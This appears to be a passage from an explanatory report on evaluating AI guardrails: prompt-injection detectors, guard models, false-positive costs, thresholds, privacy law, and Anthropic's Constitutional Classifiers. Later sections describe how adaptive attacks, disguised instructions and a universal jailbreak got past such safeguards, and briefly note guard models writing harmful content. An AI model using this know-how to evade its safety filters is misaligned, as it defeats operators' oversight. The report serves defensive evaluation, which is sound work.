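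This test couldn't show how good the output filters were, despite their very low percentages in the last column. For that column, Unit 42 switched off the input filters and sent all 123 jailbreaks to the model. The model often refused, which left the output filter nothing to block. The percentages are shares of all 123 jailbreaks, not of the harmful answers the model wrote. If the model had written only four harmful answers, a filter that blocked two of them would have caught half but scored 1.6%.

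The filters did miss some harmful answers, so refusals don't explain everything. A better test gives the filter answers that are actually harmful. Waibl and colleagues did this in BELLS-O with 1,000 answers from a model altered to refuse very little. Five systems caught 94% to 96% of them. Two of the five, the guard models Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, each flagged at most 0.3% of harmless answers. Output filters can therefore work well on undisguised harmful text, although BELLS-O did not test the big cloud platforms' built-in output filters.

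### Tests that vendors run themselves

Many published rankings come from companies that sell one of the ranked products. *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, a leaderboard from GuardionAI, ranks the company's own detector first.

| Product | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI ModernGuard | 84.6% | 16.3% | 86.3% |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | 27.9% | 2.4% | 43.0% |
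| Google Model Armor | 10.7% | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 5.7% | 0.3% | 10.8% |

The leaderboard ranks products by F1, which favors detectors that flag a lot of text when most of the texts are attacks. The published rates imply that about 59% of the texts in this test were attacks. A detector that flagged every text would have 59% precision and a 100% detection rate, for an F1 of about 74%, and would rank second, well ahead of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. GuardionAI's product did catch far more attacks than the others, but its 16.3% false-positive rate would be a serious problem in a customer-service chatbot.

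Palit and Woods, who sell no competing product, found that Prompt Shields caught between 36% and 48% of the attacks in their own test set, so the low figure for Microsoft is not necessarily a result of bias. No other test described here supports the figures for Google and Amazon, since Unit 42 did not name its three platforms.

Guardrails AI runs another ranking, the AI Guardrails Index. Waibl and colleagues report that it covers 24 systems and six kinds of check, and that the company's own products lead most of the categories. Guardrails AI states in *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* that it has published the data and code. Competitors can therefore rerun the test and look for errors, though the company still has a conflict of interest. They can also train on the data, so the index may become less informative over time.

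Red Hat has compared its guardrails with a newer kind of product, the decision model, which doesn't write text but answers set questions with a choice or a score and a probability. TypeSafe AI released one, Jev, in September 2026. *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions* (Witteveen, 2026) reports the maker's figures, which are a typical response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens. At that price, checking 1,000 messages of 100 tokens each would cost about 0.4 cents, plus the cost of the questions. That is close to the price of running Qwen3Guard in batches, and less than a hundredth of what GPT-5.2 cost in BELLS-O.

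*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety performance, cost and delay. Red Hat has a stake in the outcome because it partners with the chip company NVIDIA to develop and support NeMo Guardrails (Red Hat, *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails*, 2026), and its OpenShift AI platform runs that software for customers. The comparison is best read as one supplier's assessment of a possible rival.

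### Why the figures disagree

The results for Lakera Guard show how far the figures for a single product can diverge.

| Test | Attacks or harmful requests caught | Harmless texts flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point's claim (2025) | Above 98% | Below 0.5% | Under 50 ms |
| Palit and Woods, text only | 50% | 6% | 66 ms |
| Palit and Woods, with instructions | 71% | 14% | 305 ms |
| Palit and Woods, public injection set | 71% | 0.7% | 51 ms |
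| Waibl and colleagues, harmful requests | 90% | 20% | 210 ms |
| Waibl and colleagues, jailbreaks | 95% | 82% | 210 ms |
| Waibl and colleagues, injections | 96% | 14% | 210 ms |

The choice of attacks accounts for much of the difference in detection rates. Palit and Woods wrote some of their attacks by hand and generated the rest with three automated tools. With the application's instructions included, Lakera Guard caught every attack from one tool but only 17% of those from another. A tester who took 90% of the attacks from the first tool and 10% from the second would report a detection rate of about 92%, while one who reversed the proportions would report about 25%. The groups were small, so these percentages are rough, but Microsoft's product had a similar gap, catching 88% from the first tool and 12% from the second.

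The harmless texts in a test affect its results as much as the attacks do. Lakera Guard flagged 0.7% of the 399 harmless texts in the public injection set from the company deepset, which is close to Check Point's claim. Palit and Woods made their own set harder by using attackers' methods to write roughly a quarter of the harmless prompts. A vendor can therefore truthfully report a very low false-positive rate if its harmless examples look nothing like attacks.

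Delay depends on the length of the text and on which steps the tester times. Lakera Guard took under 70 milliseconds on short prompts, but more than four times as long when Palit and Woods added the system prompts. The BELLS-O figure includes internet travel time from a server in the US. Check Point's figure may cover only the detector's processing time, which is shorter than the delay a customer would notice.

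#### Settings and prompts

Testers also choose a product's settings, which can change its result as much as switching to another product. Qwen3Guard sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe. Waibl and colleagues counted controversial texts as harmful, and the 8-billion-parameter model caught 94.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate in their test. If they had counted only unsafe texts, the same model would have caught 82.3% and ranked below several competitors.

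A product's default setting may not suit the test or the buyer. Saha (2026) warns in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people use decision models' default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it works for their task. A comparison of two products at their defaults partly reflects how cautious each vendor guessed its customers want to be. It would be fairer to set each product to the same false-positive rate and then compare detection rates, as Liu did with open detectors. That isn't always possible with a commercial product that returns only a verdict or a few confidence levels.

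A general-purpose model's accuracy also depends on how its prompt is worded. Waibl and colleagues tried three prompts on the moderation requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 74.5% accurate with the shortest prompt and 84.5% accurate with either of the two longer ones. GPT-5.2 did best with the shortest, at 93.9%, and fell to 86.1% with one of the longer ones. They used the shortest prompt for every model so that all had the same instructions, and they acknowledge that this understates how accurate Sonnet can be.

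#### Contamination

Products can also score well because their developers trained them on the test data. Palit and Woods suspected this with the deepset collection, which has been public since 2023, because every product except Rebuff, whose accuracy barely differed, was more accurate on it than on their own text-only prompts. This is weak evidence, because about 60% of the deepset texts are harmless, compared with 24% of their own prompts, and a product that seldom flags anything is more accurate when more of the texts are harmless. LLM Guard, for example, was 67% accurate on their prompts and 76% accurate on deepset, even though the share of attacks it caught fell from 60% to 41%.

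*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard's score fell from 91.0% on public benchmark prompts to 33.8% on new prompts, while the score of IBM's guard model, Granite Guardian 3.2, fell only 6.5 points. The paper suggests that contaminated training data may explain such gaps. It also found that two guard models sometimes wrote harmful content instead of judging it, including Granite Guardian, despite its smaller drop on new prompts.

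Qwen3Guard's first place in BELLS-O is hard to attribute to memorised examples. About 420 of the 1,100 harmful requests came from public collections. Even if Qwen3Guard caught all of those, it must have caught more than 90% of the rest, which Waibl and colleagues wrote or generated themselves. The 2025 study used adversarial attacks, while the moderation requests in BELLS-O were undisguised, so prompt difficulty probably explains some of the difference between their results.

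Newly generated tests can give some systems an advantage too. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from the French company Mistral caught about 97% of harmful requests and came first by a wide margin. Waibl and colleagues doubted the result because they had used an altered Mistral model to write some of the requests. They had an unrelated model reword those 380 requests, and the Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely moved. The original score was apparently higher because the requests were written in the style of a closely related model. A vendor that generates its test data with the same model it used for its training data could get a similar boost, even if the two sets have no texts in common.

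#### Changes to the product

Updates to a hosted product can also make two tests disagree. In the test by Palit and Woods, Lakera Guard caught 71% of the injections in the deepset collection and flagged 0.7% of the harmless texts. In BELLS-O, it caught 96% of injections and flagged 14% of harmless texts, averaged over the deepset collection and one other. Both rates could have risen because Lakera lowered its default threshold or retrained the detector between the tests, though the second collection may account for part of the change.

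## What do false alarms cost, and how is a detector checked on live traffic?

Three-quarters of the prompts in Palit and Woods's test were attacks. Attacks are probably rare in a company's live traffic, so most of a detector's alarms there can be false even if it does very well in a test.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose an AI service gets a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks and 999,000 are harmless. The table compares a day's results for two detectors. One has the rates at the limits of Check Point's claim for Lakera Guard, and the other has the rates Palit and Woods measured for the same product when they included the application's instructions.

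| | 98% detection, 0.5% false positives | 71% detection, 14% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 980 | 710 |
| Attacks missed | 20 | 290 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 4,995 | 139,860 |
| All requests flagged | 5,975 | 140,570 |
| Precision | 16.4% | 0.5% |

With the claimed rates, about five alarms in six are false. With the measured rates, only one alarm in 198 is real. The general formula is:

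precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here *b* is the share of requests that are attacks (the base rate), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. With the claimed rates, this gives (0.98 × 0.001) / (0.98 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.999) = 0.00098 / 0.005975 ≈ 0.164.

When attacks are this rare, precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate. Catching every attack would raise precision from 16.4% to only 16.7%, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to 66%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate must be about 0.1%, roughly the share of traffic that is attacks. Jacob and colleagues' detector, which caught 65% of attacks at that false-positive rate, would have a precision of 39% on this traffic.

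The rate of one attack per thousand requests is an assumption, and a public chatbot may attract many more attacks than an internal one. The 14% false-positive rate is also probably higher than ordinary customers would see, because Palit and Woods used attackers' methods to write some of their harmless prompts. But even a much more accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were that rare. *PIDS-Bench* describes a DeBERTa classifier with an F1 of almost 99% on the paper's main test. The classifier's precision would be 89% if one request in ten were an attack, and 7% if one in a thousand were.

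### What a false alarm costs

If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alarm, 5,975 alarms a day take about 199 hours, a full day's work for 25 people. The detector with the measured rates would need almost 600 reviewers. Few companies would pay for either, so most alarms would go unread and the users would not get an answer. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that false alarms also reduce trust in the safeguard, and therefore evaluates detectors at low false-positive rates. Reviewers who see five false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss the real ones too.

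Liu measured how often false alarms would end an agent's task by running the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attack, so every result was harmless. Protect AI's second model flagged 30% of the results, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 0.6%, which would have stopped 2% of the tasks. PIGuard scored a short message confirming a password change at 1.00 and flagged it.

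Protect AI's model flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails in the same study, so a low false-positive rate on everyday text doesn't guarantee a low rate on tool results. But detectors with few false alarms in AgentDojo mostly also had few in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with a different data format. Detection rates carry over much less well, so a company choosing a detector for an agent can learn more from another agent test's false-positive rates than from its detection rates.

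### Over-sensitivity to trigger words

Many false alarms come from words that often appear in attacks, such as the "Forget" at the start of the lawnmower order.

*InjecGuard* (2024), the paper behind the detector now called PIGuard, introduced NotInject, a test for this weakness. Its developers listed words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts and removed the irrelevant ones. They then had language models use the remaining words to write 339 harmless prompts, so any alarm on them is false. Of these prompts, 113 contain one of the words, 113 contain two and 113 contain three.

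In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five injection detectors on the prompts with three trigger words, then deleted the trigger words and ran the detectors again. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Three trigger words | Trigger words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
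| Protect AI's second model | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The trigger words caused more than half of the false alarms from Protect AI's model, and most of those from Prompt Guard 2. Lakera Guard still flagged almost half the prompts after the words were gone, so it was probably reacting to something else, such as the prompts' subject or style. The researchers don't give its version or settings. The detectors from FMOPS and deepset flag so much harmless text that we learn little more about them from NotInject. Liu left both out of the main comparison because they flagged every harmless passage of software documentation.

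Guard models that look for harmful content do much better on NotInject. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested eight of them:

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
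| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

A low score here doesn't mean a guard model detects injections well, because a model that flags almost nothing also scores 0%. ShieldGemma's smallest version, for example, caught only 18% of harmful requests in BELLS-O.

Guard models have trigger words too. Lek and colleagues also used PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of them and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged 20%, although Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 everyday requests in BELLS-O. The researchers' own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged 12%. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a prompt and compares how well it can predict them on the assumption that the prompt is safe and on the assumption that it is unsafe. Because the score depends on the whole text, a single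 alarming word should have less influence.

Fixed patterns are especially prone to false alarms. The pattern list in *PIDS-Bench* flagged 23% of 1,472 harmless prompts that were chosen or written to resemble attacks, but only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test. A simple classifier based on word counts gave a score of 0.85 to a harmless request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks.

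Developers often try to fix over-sensitivity by adding harmless examples with suspicious words to the training data. *PIDS-Bench* added 419 such examples and retrained its DeBERTa classifier. False positives fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar harmless prompts written for the paper. On 872 harmless prompts from public collections, selected for topics such as security and instructions, they fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. A vendor could therefore nearly eliminate false alarms on its own test examples without helping its customers much.

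Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Before the retraining, the classifier gave about a third of the 1,472 harmless prompts a score of 0.9 or more. No threshold allowed it to keep its F1 at 95% or higher while flagging fewer than 10% of the prompts from public collections. These prompts are much harder to classify than ordinary traffic, but a company whose staff discuss security or write prompts for a living would see many like them.

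### Security, usability and delay in an AI tutor

A programming tutor has to stop students from extracting complete solutions without blocking their questions. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) compared several defences on 369 attacks and 111 harmless questions, all synthetic, in English and Brazilian Portuguese. Maiorano's own pipeline looks for fixed patterns, checks the structure of the text and puts markers around the student's code. It also monitors repeated attempts, but the test used single messages, so that monitoring had no effect.

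| Defence | Attacks missed | Harmless questions flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns only | 69.7% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
| Maiorano's pipeline | 46.3% | 0% | 2.5 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, threshold 0.03 | 38.5% | 3.6% | 74 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, threshold 0.05 | 40.7% | 0% | – |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced | 0% | 16.2% | 1.5 s |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive | 2.4% | 0% | About 1.7 s |

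The pipeline raised no false alarms, which is why Maiorano presents it as the choice that protects usability. Two other configurations also raised none, and they missed fewer attacks. One of them, the permissive version of NeMo Guardrails with GPT-4.1 as its judge, missed only 9 of the 369. The pipeline's real advantages are that it is fast and has no per-query charge, whereas NeMo Guardrails cost $12.50 per 1,000 queries in its balanced configuration.

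The false-positive rates are uncertain because the test included only 111 harmless questions. Even a detector that flagged none of them could have a true false-positive rate of up to 2.7%, or 270 wrongly blocked questions per 10,000 harmless ones. The false alarms may also affect some students more than others. The balanced version of NeMo Guardrails flagged 6 of the 21 harmless questions written in the style of a curious beginner, but only 1 of the 22 written in the style of a security tester.

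The pipeline missed 73.5% of attacks in Portuguese, compared with 25.1% in English. Maiorano attributes much of the gap to a lack of Portuguese patterns.

Maiorano also sent the 171 attacks that got past the pipeline to a tutor running on GPT-4.1. The model provider's filter stopped 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. An automated check found no leaked solutions, though it may have overlooked subtle ones. This suggests that the missed attacks would have done little harm. But Maiorano does not report running the same test on the 198 attacks the pipeline blocked. If the tutor would have refused those too, the pipeline added little protection.

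### How companies set thresholds

A company can find a suitable threshold by running the product in log-only mode first. Suppose the garden shop records scores for 20,000 messages and will accept false alarms on 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 20. An employee reads the messages from the highest score down. If the top 30 consist of 10 attacks and 20 harmless messages, the shop can set the threshold just below the thirtieth score.

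The trial has to be long enough to support the false-positive rate being claimed. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* harmless messages, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). To support a claim of less than 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 harmless messages without a false alarm. For an agent, the shop could also use Liu's method of running known tasks in a test environment, where it controls the data and knows that every result is harmless.

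A log-only trial reveals much less about missed attacks. In the million-request example, the detector with the claimed rates misses 20 attacks among 994,025 unflagged requests, so staff would have to read about 50,000 of these to find one. A company can instead send its own test attacks through the system, but this only measures how well the detector catches the kinds of attack the company already knows.

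#### A threshold for each application

The best threshold also depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed attack and *p* the probability that a message is an attack. Blocking the message has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and letting it through has an expected cost of *pM*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

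If a false alarm costs the shop £2 and a missed attack on an agent that issues refunds costs £198, the shop should block any message to that agent with more than a 1% probability of being an attack. For an assistant that only answers questions, a missed attack might also cost £2, which gives a threshold of 50%. This is why one threshold rarely suits every application. The calculation needs accurate probabilities, which detectors' scores often aren't, so in practice the shop would have to measure error rates at several thresholds and compare them.

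Another reason to set thresholds separately is that error rates vary with subject matter. In *PIDS-Bench*, a classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model, flagged about 25% of harmless legal texts at a threshold of 0.5, but only 1% of financial texts and 0.2% of medical ones. It caught nearly all the attacks in those three fields, but only 44% of those in programming.

Retraining a detector can also change its best threshold substantially. The researchers trained the same DeBERTa classifier five times, changing only the random starting point. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, even though the five versions performed almost equally well at their own best thresholds.

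#### Human review and appeals

A company can set two thresholds, so that the product blocks messages with very high scores, passes those with low scores and sends the rest to a person. Human review works for a refund request that can wait an hour, but less well for a live conversation. Staff also can't correct false alarms with very high scores, such as the harmless prompts that scored above 0.9, unless they review some of the blocked messages. Checking a random sample of blocked messages gives an estimate of precision and takes much less work than reading them all.

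Appeals let users report mistakes that reviewers would not otherwise see. The refusal message can include a link to report an error or a way to reach an employee. Maiorano's tutor shows blocked students a message saying that they seem to be asking for a complete solution and offering to work through the problem with them. A student with a legitimate question can then reword it.

Appeals are a poor measure of how many false alarms occur, because many people give up instead of appealing. If 5% of the 4,995 wrongly blocked users appealed, the company would receive about 250 appeals a day and never hear about the other 4,745 mistakes. Attackers can appeal too, so staff shouldn't add every appealed message to the training data as a harmless example. Users whose attacks got through have no reason to report them.

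### Why live accuracy is hard to measure

All these methods require someone to read messages, which staff may not be allowed to do. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) describes this problem from inside Microsoft. Privacy policies and contracts can forbid people to inspect live prompts, and major AI platforms offer configurations that keep no data or give the platform's operators no access to it. Many commercial guardrails also return only a verdict, without a score. Without access to prompts or scores, a guardrail's operator can count how many prompts it blocked but can't tell how many of those decisions were right.

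Public test results are a weak substitute for checking the detector on the company's own traffic, which may look very different. An unexpected rise in blocked messages could mean that an attack is under way, that customers have started asking about a new product, or that the vendor has changed the detector.

#### Using a second model to check the guardrail

CorrectGuard (Faulkner et al., October 2026) uses a second model that reads the prompt and the guardrail's verdict and estimates whether the verdict is right. The second model learns this from labeled public datasets, so nobody has to read the company's own prompts.

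The researchers tested the method on three open guard models and 13 public datasets. They held out one dataset at a time and trained or prompted the second model with examples from the other 12, to imitate a move to unfamiliar traffic. The table gives averages over the datasets, and its last column shows how often the best version of the second model was right about the guard model's decision.

| Guard model | Attacks and harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | Correct decisions | Second model's accuracy |
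|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 59% | 10% | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 46% | 7% | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 49% | 6% | 69% | 83% |

The miss rates are high partly because several of the test datasets consist of indirect injections, which guard models are poorly suited to detect.

Granite Guardian's decisions were correct 58% of the time, so the second model's 84% accuracy in judging them is a large gain over assuming they were all correct. In all three cases, the best version of the second model was GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt. But when a guardrail has only two possible verdicts, correctly judging whether a verdict is right also identifies the correct label. The gain may therefore come mostly from GPT-5.4 being a better detector than a small guard model. A company that can afford to run GPT-5.4 on every prompt could consider using it as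 the guardrail.

Smaller, cheaper models can select the prompts that most need a second check. Faulkner and colleagues used them to rank guard models' decisions from most to least likely to be correct. A company that accepted a 15% error rate among the decisions it kept could keep 38% to 52% of them, depending on the guard model, and send the rest to a stronger evaluator. At a service with a million requests a day, that evaluator would have a heavy load. The researchers measured these shares on the test data, so a company that had to choose the cut-off in advance might do worse.

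The method can't reliably estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy. Even in the best case, the second model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. For example, the estimate might be 90% when the guardrail's true accuracy was closer to 70%.

The gains also varied between datasets. For Granite Guardian, the best version helped on 11 of the 13 but not on OpenOrca, which contains only harmless prompts. This matters because live traffic is also mostly harmless. A guardrail that rarely flags harmless prompts is already right nearly all the time, so a second model can correct few errors and could easily add new ones.

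#### When even a model may not read the prompts

Some privacy rules also prevent another model from reading the prompts. For this case, Faulkner and colleagues remove personal details from each prompt with Presidio and convert the rest into an embedding of 3,072 numbers. They keep only the sign of each number, stored as a one or a zero, and then add random errors to make the original text harder to recover.

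This protects privacy but discards most of the useful information. Compared with always trusting the guardrail, a small model that used these fingerprints did better by 0.9 percentage points for Granite Guardian and 3.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard, but slightly worse for Qwen3Guard. With errors limited to 10%, it could keep 14% of gpt-oss-safeguard's decisions and less than 2% of the decisions by each of the other two. Full embeddings worked better for Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard, but other researchers have shown that much of a text can be reconstructed from its embedding.

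Faulkner and colleagues used open guard models as stand-ins for commercial products and did not test CorrectGuard on live traffic. A company could use CorrectGuard to choose which decisions to recheck, but would still need some labelled examples from its own traffic to measure its guardrail's accuracy.

### What inspection costs in privacy

A high false-positive rate is a privacy problem as well as a nuisance. Every check processes the user's text, and many products also keep a copy. In the million-request example, a log of everything the first detector flagged would gain 4,995 harmless messages a day, about five for every attack. After 90 days it would hold almost 450,000 of them. With the measured rates of 71% and 14%, the log would contain 197 harmless messages for every attack.

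A data-leak prevention log is riskier still, because it collects the messages that contain confidential data. If the product masks a card number before the message reaches the model but logs the original message, the number is still in the log, where attackers may look for it. A safer log contains the time, the rule, the score and a masked version of the text, and the company deletes it after a fixed period. However, reviewers may need the original words to decide an appeal.

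#### Outside companies

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a prompt contains information about an identifiable person. The company that decides why and how to scan prompts is the controller and has the main responsibility. A vendor that scans prompts on its behalf is a processor. They need a contract that requires the vendor to follow the company's instructions, keep the data secure, and delete or return it when the service ends. If the vendor wants to use the prompts to train its own detector, it needs its own legal basis, because the training serves the vendor's own purpose.

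The controller also needs a legal basis. For security checks this is often "legitimate interests", which requires the company to weigh its need for the check against people's privacy. The GDPR names network security as such an interest. The company must also tell people about the processing, collect no more data than it needs and keep it no longer than necessary. Sending prompts to a vendor outside the European Economic Area may require further safeguards.

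Stricter rules cover data about health, religion, sexual orientation and some other subjects. They can affect a moderation filter even if the company did not intend to collect such data. For example, a log entry that links a customer's name to the category "self-harm" may count as health data. A false alarm would then create a false record about that person's health.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Closing a customer's account or dismissing an employee because of a detector's verdict might qualify, though blocking one question about a lawnmower is very unlikely to. The person would then usually have a right to human review and to contest the decision.

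#### Monitoring employees

Scanning employees' prompts is a form of workplace monitoring, and prompts can be more revealing than most office email. An employee may ask a chatbot about an illness, a dispute with a manager or how to find another job. A browser extension that covers personal accounts may record these questions even when they have nothing to do with work.

European regulators generally don't accept employees' consent as a legal basis for monitoring, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to privacy, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring. In Germany, employers also need the agreement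 of the works council, if there is one, before they introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour.

Employers can reduce the intrusion by running the detector on the employee's computer, sending only serious alerts to the security team, and excluding personal accounts from scanning. Blocking unapproved AI services at work prevents many of the same leaks without anyone reading a private conversation, although some employees may then use their phones instead.

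## What can detection not guarantee, and what must stand beside it?

A detector can't guarantee protection against an attacker who keeps trying, even if the company sets its threshold carefully, keeps false alarms manageable and handles its logs lawfully.

### What a score on known attacks leaves out

A detection rate counts every attack on the tester's list equally, but an attacker can choose whichever one works. If a detector catches 990 of 1,000 known attacks, its detection rate is 99%, but an attacker who finds one of the other ten can send it to every company that uses the product. An attacker can also write new attacks in response to the detector, and a fixed list won't include them.

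*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past three of four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The study tested 12 defences in all, and the developers of most of them had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues favoured the attacker by allowing plenty of computing power and letting the automated attacker see each detector's verdict and confidence score. They wanted to know whether a defence could fail, and did not measure how much effort breaking one would take in practice.

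The attacker in *AutoDojo* was more limited. It learned only whether its attempts had succeeded, and it had six rounds to improve each attack. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against an agent running GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI's detector | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

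PIGuard cut the success rate of adaptive attacks by almost half, from 52.4% without a defence, though its perfect score on the fixed attacks was misleading. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time.

Human attackers may do better than either automated attacker. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios. The automated attack succeeded in 69% of them.

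### Why a stricter filter would block real work

A hostile instruction can look exactly like ordinary business text. Suppose the garden shop gets 1,000 emails a year asking it to send order records to a new address, and one comes from a thief who uses the same wording as the rest. A detector that reads only the text has to give all 1,000 the same score, so any threshold either blocks the 999 real requests along with the thief's or lets them all through.

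Many of the attacks that succeeded in Nasr and colleagues' tests were not obviously harmful. The detectors could not have flagged them without raising many more false alarms, which already stop agents from finishing ordinary tasks.

In *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails*, Vissers proposes watching the agent's behaviour instead of the text, because the same text can be an attack in one application and harmless in another. Vissers's company, Blue41, sells a product that learns how each agent normally behaves and flags unusual behaviour. This could catch an attack with innocent wording, but it may also flag a legitimate new task, and Vissers gives no error rates.

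Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) points out that a filter has to be fast, so it usually runs on a less capable model than the one it protects. The main model may then interpret a disguised instruction that the filter missed. A filter as capable as the main model would make every request slower and more expensive. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks by Nasr and colleagues.

### The case for detectors

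Most attackers don't have the skill or resources of a research team. Many copy public attacks, which detectors are good at recognising. Nasr and colleagues accept this, and call detectors useful because they are easy to deploy and stop some opportunistic attacks, but only as a limited part of a broader defence.

Detectors also increase the number of attempts an attacker needs and make the attack easier to notice. Suppose an injection works on an unprotected agent once in ten attempts. If a detector stops 90% of attempts, independently of whether they would have worked, the attacker needs an average of 100 attempts instead of 10, and about 90 of them set off an alarm. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises companies to log failed tool calls for a similar reason. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed attempts can reveal it before it succeeds.

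A vendor can then use what it learns to update the detector for every customer, so an attack that worked one day may fail the next. A test of one fixed version can't show this change.

This argument is weaker if attackers can practise in private. Anyone can download PIGuard or Prompt Guard and test attacks on it without leaving a trace in a company's logs, and an attacker may be able to open an account with a commercial service. By the time the attack reaches the company, it may no longer trigger any alerts.

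People also disagree about whether partial protection is good enough. Willison (2025), a software developer, argues that a defence against prompt injection is inadequate if it works only 99% of the time, because parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely when programmers use them correctly. That is a reasonable standard for a security fix, but nobody has found an equivalent for prompt injection. Until someone does, a 99% filter is worth having, provided the attacks it misses can't do much damage.

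### The best case for heavy investment in classifiers

Anthropic has put unusual effort into classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company trains them. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow and block. For example, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude generates examples of allowed and blocked content, and Anthropic uses them to train one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's answers.

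Anthropic first invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of trying, 183 people found none. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

An improved version reduced the success rate of 10,000 AI-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It used 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not a statistically significant change. In February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking this version in a public trial with eight questions. For the first five days, no one got answers to all eight. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Real attackers would probably have had a harder time, because the participants had an automatic grader to show them their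 progress and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the trial.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which judges each answer together with the request. It has two stages. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to Claude's internal state, checks every conversation at almost no cost. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two logits:

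final logit = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives 2.0 (probably harmful) and the classifier gives −1.0 (probably harmless), the combined score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65. The classifier lowers the score but doesn't fully cancel the probe's contribution.

The table compares four designs. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

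| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious failures | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

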